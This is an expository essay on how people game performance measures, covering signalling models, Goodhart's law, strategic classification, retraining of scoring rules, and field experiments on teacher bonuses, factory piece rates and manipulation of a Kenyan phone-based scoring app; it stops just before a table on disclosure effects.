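The rise to 0.95 follows the logic of Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling, in which more able people find it easier to do what employers observe, so they do more of it. Suppose an applicant of quality q > 0 needs b²/(2q) units of effort to add b points, and each point is worth half a unit to the applicant. The applicant's net gain is b/2 − b²/(2q), which is largest at b = q/2. Better applicants therefore add more points, and the gaps between applicants widen relative to luck.

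Frankel and Kartik explain in a companion paper that in the standard version without luck, the employer can infer everyone's quality exactly. The applicants' extra effort need not be useful to anyone. Pure gaming can therefore make an evaluator more accurate, even though it burdens applicants and doesn't improve their work.

Spence's result requires that how hard it is for people to send a signal depends only on their quality. If it also depends on their free time, money or scruples, some of the muddling returns. The companion paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives examples in which gaming can be linked to quality negatively or positively. Online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which makes the link negative. School pupils from better-off families tend to have both better preparation and more help with tests,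 so there the link is positive. A college may also value the ability to study for a test because it helps in later courses, in which case what looks like gaming gives the college some of the information it wants.

### The same correlation with different people at the top

A correlation of 0.67 can also arise when a few applicants cheat by a large amount. Suppose one applicant in a hundred sees the marking scheme in advance and adds ten points, while nobody else games the test. The variance of gaming is then 0.99, so the variance and the correlation are both almost the same as before. The table shows the average quality of the people the firm would hire, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

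| | Correlation of grade and quality | Top half hired | Top 1% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| Gaming varies normally across applicants | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| One in a hundred adds ten points | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.0 |

If a few applicants see the marking scheme for a hiring test in advance, a firm that hires half of all applicants is barely affected, but a firm that hires the top 1% hires only people who saw the scheme, and they are no better than average. The effect of gaming on accuracy therefore depends on how selective the decision is and how large the largest errors are.

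In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, too, very large errors can make the highest scorers worse than merely high ones. This can happen when the errors follow a power law. A poor candidate needs a bigger error than a good one to reach a very high score, and power-law errors tend to overshoot in proportion to their size. Among candidates who reach that score, the poor ones therefore tend to score higher. If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution and the goal has an upper limit, choosing ever higher scores eventually stops helping but does no harm.

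For power-law errors and a goal with an upper bound, the paper derives a rough limit on selectivity. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The derivation assumes small errors, so it is less reliable at lower correlations, and it doesn't apply to normally distributed errors. Gaming adds to the gap between measure and goal, so a few people with a very effective trick can give an otherwise well-behaved test the most harmful kind of errors.

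Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal, which is closer to gaming. They found that when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among top scorers shrinks towards zero, but the quality of the people selected keeps rising. They call this effect benign. The drop in correlation among a firm's new hires, which occurs even without gaming, is an early stage of it. They also constructed a case in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have thinner tails, so thin tails alone don't guarantee safety.

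### Detecting distortion from records

People who game a measure usually hide it. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed looking instead at how the association between the measure and the true goal changes when the measure begins to count. They applied the idea to agencies in a US job-training programme. Their test has two criteria, which Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, state as follows:

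- If the correlation between measure and goal falls when the measure gets more relative weight in pay, the measure is distorted.
- If the covariance also falls, and overall incentives have not weakened, people are gaming the measure.

A small model shows why. Keep quality and luck as before, but let a bonus lead each worker to add s points, where s varies across workers with variance S and is unrelated to quality. Each added point is worth h to the employer. The measured score is q + e + s and the true value is q + h·s, so

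covariance = 1 + h·S

correlation = (1 + h·S) / √((1.25 + S)(1 + h²·S)).

If the measure is undistorted, each added point is worth a full point and h is 1. The correlation is then √((1 + S)/(1.25 + S)), which rises as the bonus gets stronger and S grows. A fall therefore means that h is not 1. The covariance falls only if h is negative, meaning that workers raise their scores in ways that reduce true value. With S at 1, the figures are:

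| Worth of each added point (h) | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The table also shows that both criteria miss some distortions. The correlation stays the same when half of the added score is real, although the measure is clearly distorted. If the added points are worthless but harmless, the correlation falls but the covariance doesn't change. The covariance criterion therefore detects only gaming that damages the goal. In Sloof and van Praag's example of such gaming, client satisfaction may be a good sign of a salesperson's skill until it determines pay. The salesperson can then raise it by selling too cheaply or giving products away.

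The condition about overall incentives is needed because a weaker bonus also reduces useful effort. If workers add fewer valuable points than they did under the old scheme, S shrinks and the covariance falls without any gaming.

The small model also assumes that a worker's response doesn't depend on starting quality. Suppose a bonus leads weak workers to improve and strong ones to ease off, so that everyone moves halfway to the average in both score and true value. The correlation falls to 0.71 and the covariance to 0.25. Both criteria would then indicate distortion or gaming, even though every change in score was also a change in true value.

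Courty and Marschke's test also assumes that changes in the association come only from changes in effort. Sloof and van Praag point out that a company may adopt a measure because it has recently tracked the company's value unusually well, which raises the same doubt as the central banks' choice of money measures. They therefore compare companies that adopted the measure with similar companies that did not.

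### One rule on two populations

Computer scientists describe the same problem in terms of loss, the average penalty for wrong verdicts. Let f be a rule, x the features of a case, y the truth about it, and ℓ(f(x), y) the penalty when the verdict and the truth differ. Write D₀ for the distribution of cases before anyone responds to the rule and D(f) for the distribution once people do. Then

static loss = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over D₀

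loss under stakes = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over D(f).

The rule and the penalty are the same in both lines. Only the cases differ, and under stakes they depend on the rule itself.

In *strategic classification*, people change their features but not the truth about themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who then decides whether changing their features is worthwhile. Its example is school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a household correlates highly with a child's success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill the attic with unread ones.

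Suppose households have between 0 and 200 books, spread evenly, and that children do well exactly when the household started with more than 100. In the game, moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 units. If a book costs 0.04 units, a family will buy fewer than 50 books to get in. A school choosing a threshold faces these figures:

| Threshold | Static accuracy | Accuracy if every family responds |
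|---|---|---|
| 100 books | 100% | 75% |
| 130 books | 85% | 90% |
| 150 books | 75% | 100% |

The ranking of the rules reverses once families can buy books to qualify. At a threshold of 100, families with between 50 and 100 books buy enough to qualify. At 150, only families that started with more than 100 find it worthwhile to buy the rest. A school that tested the rules on old records would therefore reject the 150-book threshold, even though it works best in use.

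Raising the threshold works only if the scale goes high enough. If books cost 0.01 units each, families would buy up to 200 of them and the school would need a threshold of 300. Essay marks stop at 100, so if manipulation became easy enough, no threshold could separate the groups.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule for what they call *separable* costs, where each state has a cost and moving to a higher-cost state costs the difference. The rule accepts everyone whose final state has a cost above a cut-off, and labelled examples are needed only to choose the cut-off. With several features and linear costs, the rule weights each feature by how much it costs to raise, rather than by how well it predicts the truth. This result assumes that lowering one feature offsets part of the cost of raising another, which is rarely true of books and exam marks.

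The guarantee is also relative to the best accuracy any published rule could achieve against people who respond to it, which may be far below static accuracy. For general costs, even getting close to this best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. The method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming, though the spammers' costs were modelled rather than measured.

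An evaluation can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the consulting firm gives its best mentors to the hires with the highest essay grades. Those hires then do better, so the grades predict success partly by causing it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* and treat strategic classification as a special case. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that actively shape the data while no efficient test can tell their predictions from the true outcomes. The firm's grades could pass every check on new hires and still be poor evidence of who would have done well with the same mentors.

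### Stable rules, optimal rules and retraining

When a rule's accuracy drops, the natural response is to refit it on new data. If repeated refitting settles, it settles on a *stable* rule, which has the lowest loss on the cases it gives rise to. An *optimal* rule has the lowest loss after allowing for how people would respond to each alternative. In symbols, a stable rule f* minimises the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over D(f*), which stays fixed as f varies, while an optimal rule minimises it over D(f), which changes with f. An optimal rule never does worse than a stable one and often does better. In the admissions example, a threshold of 130 is stable if every family responds, because no other threshold makes fewer mistakes on the resulting data. But it wrongly admits 10% of all children, and a threshold of 150 would exclude that entire 10%.

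Frankel and Kartik's companion paper works this out for a score that feeds into a continuous decision, such as the size of a scholarship. The model leaves out luck, and a person's score is x = q + mβγ, where γ is gaming ability, β is the weight the decision gives to the score, and m measures the stakes or how easy the score is to manipulate. The user sets the decision to βx plus a constant and wants it to be as close to q as possible.

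The results below are for m and both variances equal to 1, with gaming ability unrelated to quality. The errors are calculated assuming that the constant corrects for the average amount of gaming.

| Rule | Weight β | Correlation of score and quality | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted before stakes | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Stable | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Optimal | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

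The rule fitted before stakes were attached looked perfect in testing, but in use it is no better than ignoring the score. Frankel and Kartik prove that the optimal weight on the score is lower than the stable weight whenever the stable weight is positive. This is because a small reduction from the stable weight barely worsens the fit but noticeably reduces gaming.

Keeping to the optimal rule takes commitment, because anyone who refits it on current data will find a best weight of 0.74 and be tempted to raise the weight. A bank with many competitors may have to raise it, since it loses out to them if it uses credit scores less than the data seem to justify. Sometimes a higher weight is better. If weak candidates do most of the gaming and there isn't much of it, scores bunch together, each remaining point of difference means more, and the best weight can be above 1.

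Repeated refitting doesn't always converge. In this model, data gathered under a weight of β lead to a new weight of 1/(1 + k²β²), where k is m times the standard deviation of gaming ability divided by that of quality. With k at 1, a user who starts at a weight of 1 moves to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and approaches 0.68. With k at 3, the user moves from 1 to 0.1, then to 0.92 and 0.12, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. This happens because a low weight leaves little reason to game, so the next batch of data contains little gaming and supports a high weight, which makes gaming worthwhile again. The formula implies that refitting converges when k is below 2 and usually ends in a permanent cycle when k is above 2.

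Perdomo and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions, in a much more general setting, for retraining to converge to a stable rule with nearly minimal loss. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that they assume some smoothness in how cases shift when the rule changes, instead of modelling what each person wants. Roughly, this means that a small change to the rule moves the population only a little. In the scholarship example with k at 1, the stable error of 0.32 is close to the minimum of 0.29.

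### When not everyone responds perfectly

In the usual model of a pass mark, people know the rule exactly and either move just far enough to pass or don't move at all, so scores should pile up at the pass mark and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that real scores often look different. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for the best loans, and restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York's school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted them during grading, and the jumps disappeared after a reform. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who knew the rule tended to change their behavior in the direction it rewarded, but by widely varying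 amounts.

These departures matter for retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with a single score and a pass mark, no stable rule exists if any randomly chosen fraction of people never respond while the rest respond perfectly.

In the admissions example, suppose 20% of families never buy books. At a threshold of 150, the school wrongly rejects the children of those families that have between 100 and 150 books, who make up 5% of all children. The other families in that range have all bought enough books to reach 150, so a threshold of 100 looks perfect on the current data. A school that retrains on those data therefore switches to 100, even though 150 is the best available rule. Families with between 50 and 100 books then buy enough to get in, the error rate jumps to 20%, and the school has to raise the threshold again.

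Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, across a broad class of models, planning for perfect responses also leads to the highest pass mark and so to the highest *social burden*, the average amount good candidates must spend to pass. With a pass mark of 150 books, good families spend 0.5 units on average, a quarter of what a place is worth. If 60% of families never responded, a pass mark of 100 would be more accurate, with 10% errors instead of 15%, and no good family would have to buy anything.

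An alternative model assumes that each person aims at a slightly wrong pass mark, some too high and some too low. These errors smooth out the population's response, which is enough to guarantee that a locally stable rule exists, meaning one that no small adjustment would clearly improve on the current data. This holds even if some people never respond. Such errors can therefore make an evaluator easier to maintain. With the same model, a user can estimate the optimal rule in advance from the effort and money people must spend to adapt and the size of their errors, although the user would have to measure both.

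### When a rule can bring about improvement

Buying books leaves the child no better at school, and in Frankel and Kartik's model all extra effort is gaming. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), asked when a rule can lead people to improve instead. In their model, people divide effort among activities, which affect measured features, and the rule turns those features into a score. A rule can induce an activity only if no other activity or mix of activities produces the same features for less effort.

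Suppose the consulting firm scores both an essay and an interview. An hour of learning analysis adds two points to each score. An hour of memorising phrases adds three points to the essay score only, and an hour of rehearsing anecdotes adds three to the interview score only. If only the essay counts, applicants memorise phrases. If both count equally, an hour of analysis adds four points in total and an hour of either trick adds three, so applicants learn analysis even if the firm never detects or punishes the tricks.

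If each trick adds five points instead of three, no weighting works. An applicant can spend half an hour on each trick and gain 2.5 points on both measures, which is more than the two points from learning analysis. The firm must then find another feature that the tricks don't affect or make the tricks harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that more complicated rules don't help, because if some reasonable rule can induce a given kind of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too.

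A rule can lead people to improve without ranking them more accurately. If weak applicants learn the most, the firm gets better analysts but has more trouble telling them apart. In Spence's model, the ranking is excellent even though nobody improves. A school may care mainly about improvement and an employer mainly about ranking, so the same response can be a success for one and a failure for the other.

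Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that applicants always work to raise their scores and know what each activity does. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who want only a good chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the features. An applicant who wrongly believes that phrases matter more than analysis will memorise phrases even if the rule is well designed.

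## Randomised experiments with rewarded and unrewarded tasks

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task reduces work on another if the two are substitutes and increases it if they are complements. Company records rarely show which is true, because firms that pay bonuses also differ from other firms in many other ways. In a randomised experiment, researchers avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which schools or workers get a bonus. The two groups then start out alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the bonus. The researchers also have to measure work that the bonus doesn't reward, which can be difficult, since employers often leave work unrewarded because they can't measure it.

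### Paying teachers for exam results

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools with below-average exam results in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered teachers at 50 of these schools, chosen at random, prizes such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the school's average score in the government's district exams, and 24 of the 50 schools could win one. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exams, the charity counted a missed paper as 15 marks out of 100, or zero in English, which was less than the 25 a pupil would probably have got by guessing every answer.

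The charity also set its own exams, which did not affect the prizes. The government exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while pupils had to write in most of the answers on the charity's second-year exams. The table compares prize schools with the other schools in the second year. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile.

| Second-year outcome | Counted towards prizes? | Difference in prize schools |
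|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | Yes | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Pupils sitting the government exams | Yes | +7.0 percentage points |
| Scores of those who sat them | Yes | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Pupils dropping out | Yes | −0.8 points (could be chance) |
| Scores on the charity's exams | No | −0.02 standard deviations (could be chance) |
| Teachers present at school | No | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
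| Pupils given homework | No | −0.8 points (could be chance) |
| Exam preparation sessions held | No | +7.4 points |

About two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them scored 38 on average, while the formula gave absent pupils about 13, counting the zero for English. Seven more pupils in every hundred sat the exams, which added about 1.8 marks to a school's average, while better answers added about one mark. Reducing dropout would also have raised the score, but was presumably harder than persuading enrolled pupils to pay the exam fee of about $2.

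Glewwe and colleagues found a clear change in only one of the teaching practices they measured, exam preparation. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes did not reduce absence. The preparation sessions seem to have taught some exam technique, such as never leaving a multiple-choice question blank. On the harder part of the charity's English exam, pupils in prize schools did 3.6 percentage points better on multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points better on written answers, though the gain on written answers could have been chance. This evidence on technique is weak because that part of the exam contained only four multiple-choice questions.

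The year after the prizes ended, the two groups' scores on the formula were almost equal, and their pupils were equally likely to sit the exams. The American National Bureau of Economic Research wrote in a digest of *Teacher Incentives*, an earlier version of the paper, that the test score gains "evaporated". The 2010 article supports a weaker conclusion. Exam scores in the prize schools were still 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations higher, but so many pupils had left the sample that the data are consistent with pupils keeping all of the gains or none. Teachers stopped getting extra pupils to sit the exams once the prizes ended, but it isn't clear whether pupils forgot what they had learned.

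Teachers put their extra effort into preparation sessions, with no clear loss of other work. They did not cut attendance or homework, and scores on the charity's exams stayed about the same. The estimated effect on those scores is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations. The difference between the effects on the two sets of exams could be due to chance.

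A larger experiment in India had a more favourable result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports on 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, chosen at random, teachers earned a bonus based on the whole school's improvement in maths and Telugu, the local language. In another 100 the bonus depended on the teacher's own pupils, and the last 100 had no bonus. Teachers earned 500 rupees, about $11, for each percentage point of average improvement. In the first year, only improvement above five points counted. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

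After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in Telugu. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although neither subject carried a bonus and teachers knew this by the second year.

Pupils seem to have gained in science and social studies without extra teaching in either subject, because they had improved in maths and Telugu. When Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared pupils who had made the same progress in maths and Telugu, those in bonus schools did no better in the other two subjects. Pupils who read better apparently learned more from their other lessons. One of the four estimates, for science in the second year, was slightly negative (−0.05). This is weak evidence, but it would fit a small shift of effort away from science, which better reading more than made up for.

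The tests in India were also harder to game. About 30% of the questions tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in bonus schools gained about as much on these as on textbook exercises, and about as much on new questions as on repeated ones. They improved on both written and multiple-choice questions, although in second-year Telugu the multiple-choice gain was clearly larger.

It is less clear what the Indian teachers did differently. Observers who made unannounced visits found no change in attendance or in what happened in class. In interviews, 64% of teachers in bonus schools reported special preparation for the tests, against 32% in the others. More teachers in bonus schools also reported holding extra classes after hours (16% against 5%), giving practice tests (30% against 14%) and setting extra homework (42% against 20%). Such answers need checking, because in Kenya 75% of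 teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no difference. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that most of the activities the Indian teachers reported were associated with larger gains among their pupils. The association was strongest for extra classes, but for homework it was too weak to rule out chance.

### Why the two teacher schemes differed

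Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest two reasons why rewarded tasks might not take much effort away from unrewarded ones in India. Teachers had been doing so little that a bonus could increase their total effort, and preparing pupils for exams is close to what Indian schools regard as good teaching. The first reason can't explain the difference from Kenya, because teacher absence was similar, at about 20% in Kenya and 25% in India. The size of the reward can't explain much of the difference either. A winning Kenyan teacher received between 2% and 4% of a year's salary, though only about half the schools won.

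The design of the schemes probably mattered more. In Kenya a school gained a lot when an absent pupil turned up and guessed. In India an absent pupil was counted as having made no progress or, in the second year, as having fallen back five points, so teachers gained less by bringing in a pupil who hadn't learned anything. Kenyan teachers could also prepare pupils for a single format, while the Indian tests used several kinds of question.

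Individual rewards may have helped too. In India, paying teachers for their own pupils' progress raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for school-wide bonuses. All the Kenyan prizes were school-wide. Glewwe and colleagues thought that weak group incentives might encourage teachers to raise scores with little effort, while strong individual ones might encourage real teaching. But neither experiment varied the format of the test or the penalty for absence, so we can't tell how much of the difference each feature explains.

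In both countries, the gains grew while the schemes ran. In Kenya the gain on the formula rose from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, which Glewwe and colleagues attribute to teachers learning how the scheme worked. They also note that the scheme was explicitly temporary, and that a permanent one might have encouraged teachers to invest in longer-term learning. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports results from the Indian schools over five years. Pupils who spent all five under the scheme were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.35 in language. The Indian results don't show what would happen to these gains if the bonuses stopped.

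### Paying for output when nobody checks quality

Factory work tests the model more directly, because speed and care compete for the same time. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and wedging parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made them.

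The experiment in each workplace usually lasted three days. On the first day, workers did their jobs as usual. On the second, a random half received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped on the third day. The bonus was worth about 40% of base pay. Inspectors secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker, so the researchers knew the quality of each person's work, although the workers had good reason to think nobody did.

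Compared with the first day, output rose by 9.4% with the encouraging letter and by 25.6% with the bonus. But quality fell, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the defect rate was 72% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. This percentage is hard to interpret because a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number did not affect their conclusions. The increase in the raw averages is smaller, from 1.2% of all possible mistakes on days with only the letter to 1.6% on days with the bonus. Output still rose after subtracting defective work, so whether the employer gained depends on how much a defect costs. A badly packed clock costs little, but the same increase in errors among nurses or aircraft mechanics could be unacceptable.

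The effects depended heavily on how the factory normally paid its workers.

| Usual pay | Output with letter | Output with bonus | Defect rate with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +21.1% | +50.1% | +97% |
| Piece rate | +1.2% (could be chance) | +4.9% | No clear change |

Workers on piece rates were probably already near their top speed, so the bonus had little effect on either speed or care. The published article, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), likewise reports a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. However, factories chose the type of base pay to suit their main products rather than assigning it at random, so other differences between the factories may have contributed to the contrast. The piece-rate result also doesn't show that speed and care are compatible, since these workers hardly sped up.

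Whether the employer can see quality seems to matter as much as whether the tasks compete. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on jobs whose quality managers could see. They also describe an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse. But their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

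A reward for quantity can improve quality. In *Carrots that look like sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) combined laboratory and field experiments and found that workers paid by the piece could produce more and better work than workers on a fixed wage. In a working paper, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) argue that workers don't know how well an employer can monitor them and take the offer of a piece rate as a sign of good monitoring, so they work more carefully.

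This explanation fits temporary workers, who know little about their employer, better than the Chinese workers, who knew how their factories inspected goods. It also suggests that the benefit may not last, because workers will eventually realise that nobody is checking if nobody ever sends back poor work. Quality could therefore improve in a short experiment under a scheme that would reduce it over a year.

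Gifts, as well as bonuses, can draw effort towards visible work. In a related field experiment, reported in *For love or money?*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy secretly measured every dimension of effort. They found that workers who received a gift reciprocated by doing more of the work their employer could see and less of the work it couldn't. A firm that pays no bonus may therefore still get too much visible work if its staff want to look grateful.

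### How often does unrewarded work suffer?

Economists disagree about how common the problem is. Hong and colleagues reviewed earlier research and described the results as mixed and the evidence of a trade-off as relatively weak. Several studies of company records found some support for the multitask model, but four field experiments on pay for quantity found no significant effect on quality. Others found that quality rose under high piece rates or generous flat wages. In one experiment that paid school pupils for their work, unrewarded learning suffered among weak pupils but not among strong ones.

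Hong and colleagues argue that many of these studies understate the danger because the employer could observe the unrewarded work. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have a reason to protect quality when the manager can see it, even if no bonus depends on it. In a well-known study of windscreen fitters paid by the piece, they had to replace badly fitted windscreens at their own cost, so in practice the incentive scheme covered quality too.

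The argument is persuasive, and their own experiment supports it, but a few days in five factories can't establish how often employers face such conditions. Counting studies on each side wouldn't establish it either, because if a bonus barely increases the rewarded work, as with the Chinese workers on piece rates, there is little reason to expect much loss elsewhere. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which bonuses for teachers had no effect on pupils' learning. Such studies are evidence that a bonus can fail, but provide little evidence on whether tasks compete for effort.

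Of the four main experiments, only the one in China found a clear loss of unrewarded work, and only among workers on a flat wage. The Kenyan prizes produced mostly narrow gains, the Indian bonuses improved unrewarded subjects, and the piece rates studied by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues improved quality. Bonuses therefore don't always damage unmeasured work. The risk is greatest when workers can still work much faster, when speeding up leaves less time for care, and when they believe that nobody will trace poor work to them.

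### Effort is easier to test than accuracy

Random assignment gives a reliable estimate of how a reward changes average effort and results, but it doesn't usually show whether the measure still separates good teachers or workers from bad ones. If the Kenyan prizes had inflated every school's score equally, the average would have risen but the ranking of the schools would have stayed the same.

Experiments of this kind could answer the question if researchers calculated the correlation between government and independent exam scores among the prize schools and compared it with the correlation among the others. This would avoid one weakness of Courty and Marschke's test, because schools would be chosen for the prize at random, not by a manager impressed by the measure's recent record. Glewwe and colleagues instead report differences in averages, which is what they needed to judge the programme.

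Muralidharan and Sundararaman come closer with their analysis of science and social studies. They calculated how much better each pupil did in maths and Telugu than earlier scores and background predicted, and then how strongly this unexpected progress predicted higher scores in the two unrewarded subjects. If teachers in the bonus schools had inflated the rewarded scores by coaching, progress there should have predicted the unrewarded scores less strongly than in the other schools. Seven of eight comparisons showed no significant difference. In the eighth, Telugu progress predicted higher social studies scores more strongly in the bonus schools.

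This suggests that scores in the rewarded subjects remained about as informative with rewards as without them. The check is limited because science and social studies only partly represent what a school should teach. It also concerns pupils' scores, whereas an employer would want to know whether those scores still identify good teachers. Both teacher experiments also studied only existing teachers. The Kenyan charity limited its prizes to teachers employed at the schools by March 1998, and the state government of Andhra Pradesh agreed to keep transfers to a minimum. This made the effect on existing staff easier to measure, but a permanent scheme could also change who wants to teach.

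## Experiments in which people face an algorithmic judge

The teacher experiments largely did not establish how accurate a score remains once people respond to it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured this in a field experiment in Kenya, with a phone app as the evaluator.

About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. Digital lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. According to a Bloomberg report, one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

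### Paying people to resemble high earners

Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed it. Each week the app gave users a challenge. The most elaborate challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) "if the app guesses that you are a high income earner", an intelligent person, or someone with another trait.

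The true goal was to pay each person according to their actual trait, which the researchers mostly knew from a survey at enrolment. The criterion was a weighted sum of behaviours such as calls and texts. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so for a target like income, any change people made in response to the rule was gaming.

The experiment had three parts. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. In the last part, participants faced a randomly chosen complete scoring rule, and whether the app showed it to them was also random. Those who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed how much different amounts of calling and texting would earn.

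The random payments made it possible to estimate manipulation costs. Suppose changing a weekly habit by d actions costs a person ½·c·d², so each further action is harder than the last. If the app pays β per action, the person gains β·d − ½·c·d², which is largest at d = β/c. A behaviour that responds strongly to a small payment therefore has a low c.

Participants could change how much they texted more easily than how much they called. The estimates imply that a payment of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send nearly 30 extra texts a week but make only two extra calls. Incoming calls, which depend on other people, were even harder to change, and the average length of a call hardly changed. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were measured too imprecisely to use, so the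 final estimates leave them out.

People also differed in how easily they could change their habits. Participants who reported advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier on average. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the algorithm found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences affect the algorithm's accuracy more than the average ease of changing does.

### A rule that expects people to respond

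A standard scoring rule fits the data from weeks without rewards. With one behaviour, it chooses a constant α and a weight β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·x)²,

where x is a person's natural behaviour and y is the right payment for that person. Björkegren and colleagues instead minimised the average of

(y − α − β·(x + γ·β/c))²,

where γ is the person's gaming ability. The term in the inner bracket is the behaviour they expected once the rule was in force. They called the result a *strategy-robust* rule. It is the optimal rule from Frankel and Kartik's scholarship example, extended to several behaviours and using measured costs.

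Gaming adds γ·β²/c to a person's score. The weight β is squared because it sets both the payment for each action and how far people will go to earn it. Halving the weight halves the contribution of natural behaviour but cuts that of gaming to a quarter, so it often helps to reduce the weight on something people can easily change. The exception, as in Spence's model, is when gaming is easiest for the people the user wants to select. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, simulates a case in which gaming makes even a standard rule more accurate.

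The researchers limited each rule to three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen. These are the two rules for spotting high earners:

| Weekly behaviour | Manipulation cost (c) | Standard rule, cents per action | Strategy-robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
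| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The weight on calls barely changes, while the weight on texts sent falls by nearly three-quarters. Dividing weights by costs gives the expected response, which is that a typical participant sends about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule's penalty and about three fewer under the smaller penalty.

A simulation in the paper shows how badly a standard rule can do when gaming is easy and people differ widely in their ability to do it. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once the simulated people responded. When the rule was refitted on each new batch of data, its error swung between roughly 1,500 and 4,200 in the early rounds and never settled. The strategy-robust rule looked much worse at first, with an error of 7.3, but its error was 6.9 once people responded. The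 researchers chose these conditions to make manipulation matter, so the results don't show how large the errors would typically be.

### What disclosure did to accuracy

The effects in Kenya were far milder. The table gives the error in dollars for all the target traits together. This is the root mean square of the difference between a person's payment under the rule and the payment that person should have received. Payments averaged between $3.50 and $4.

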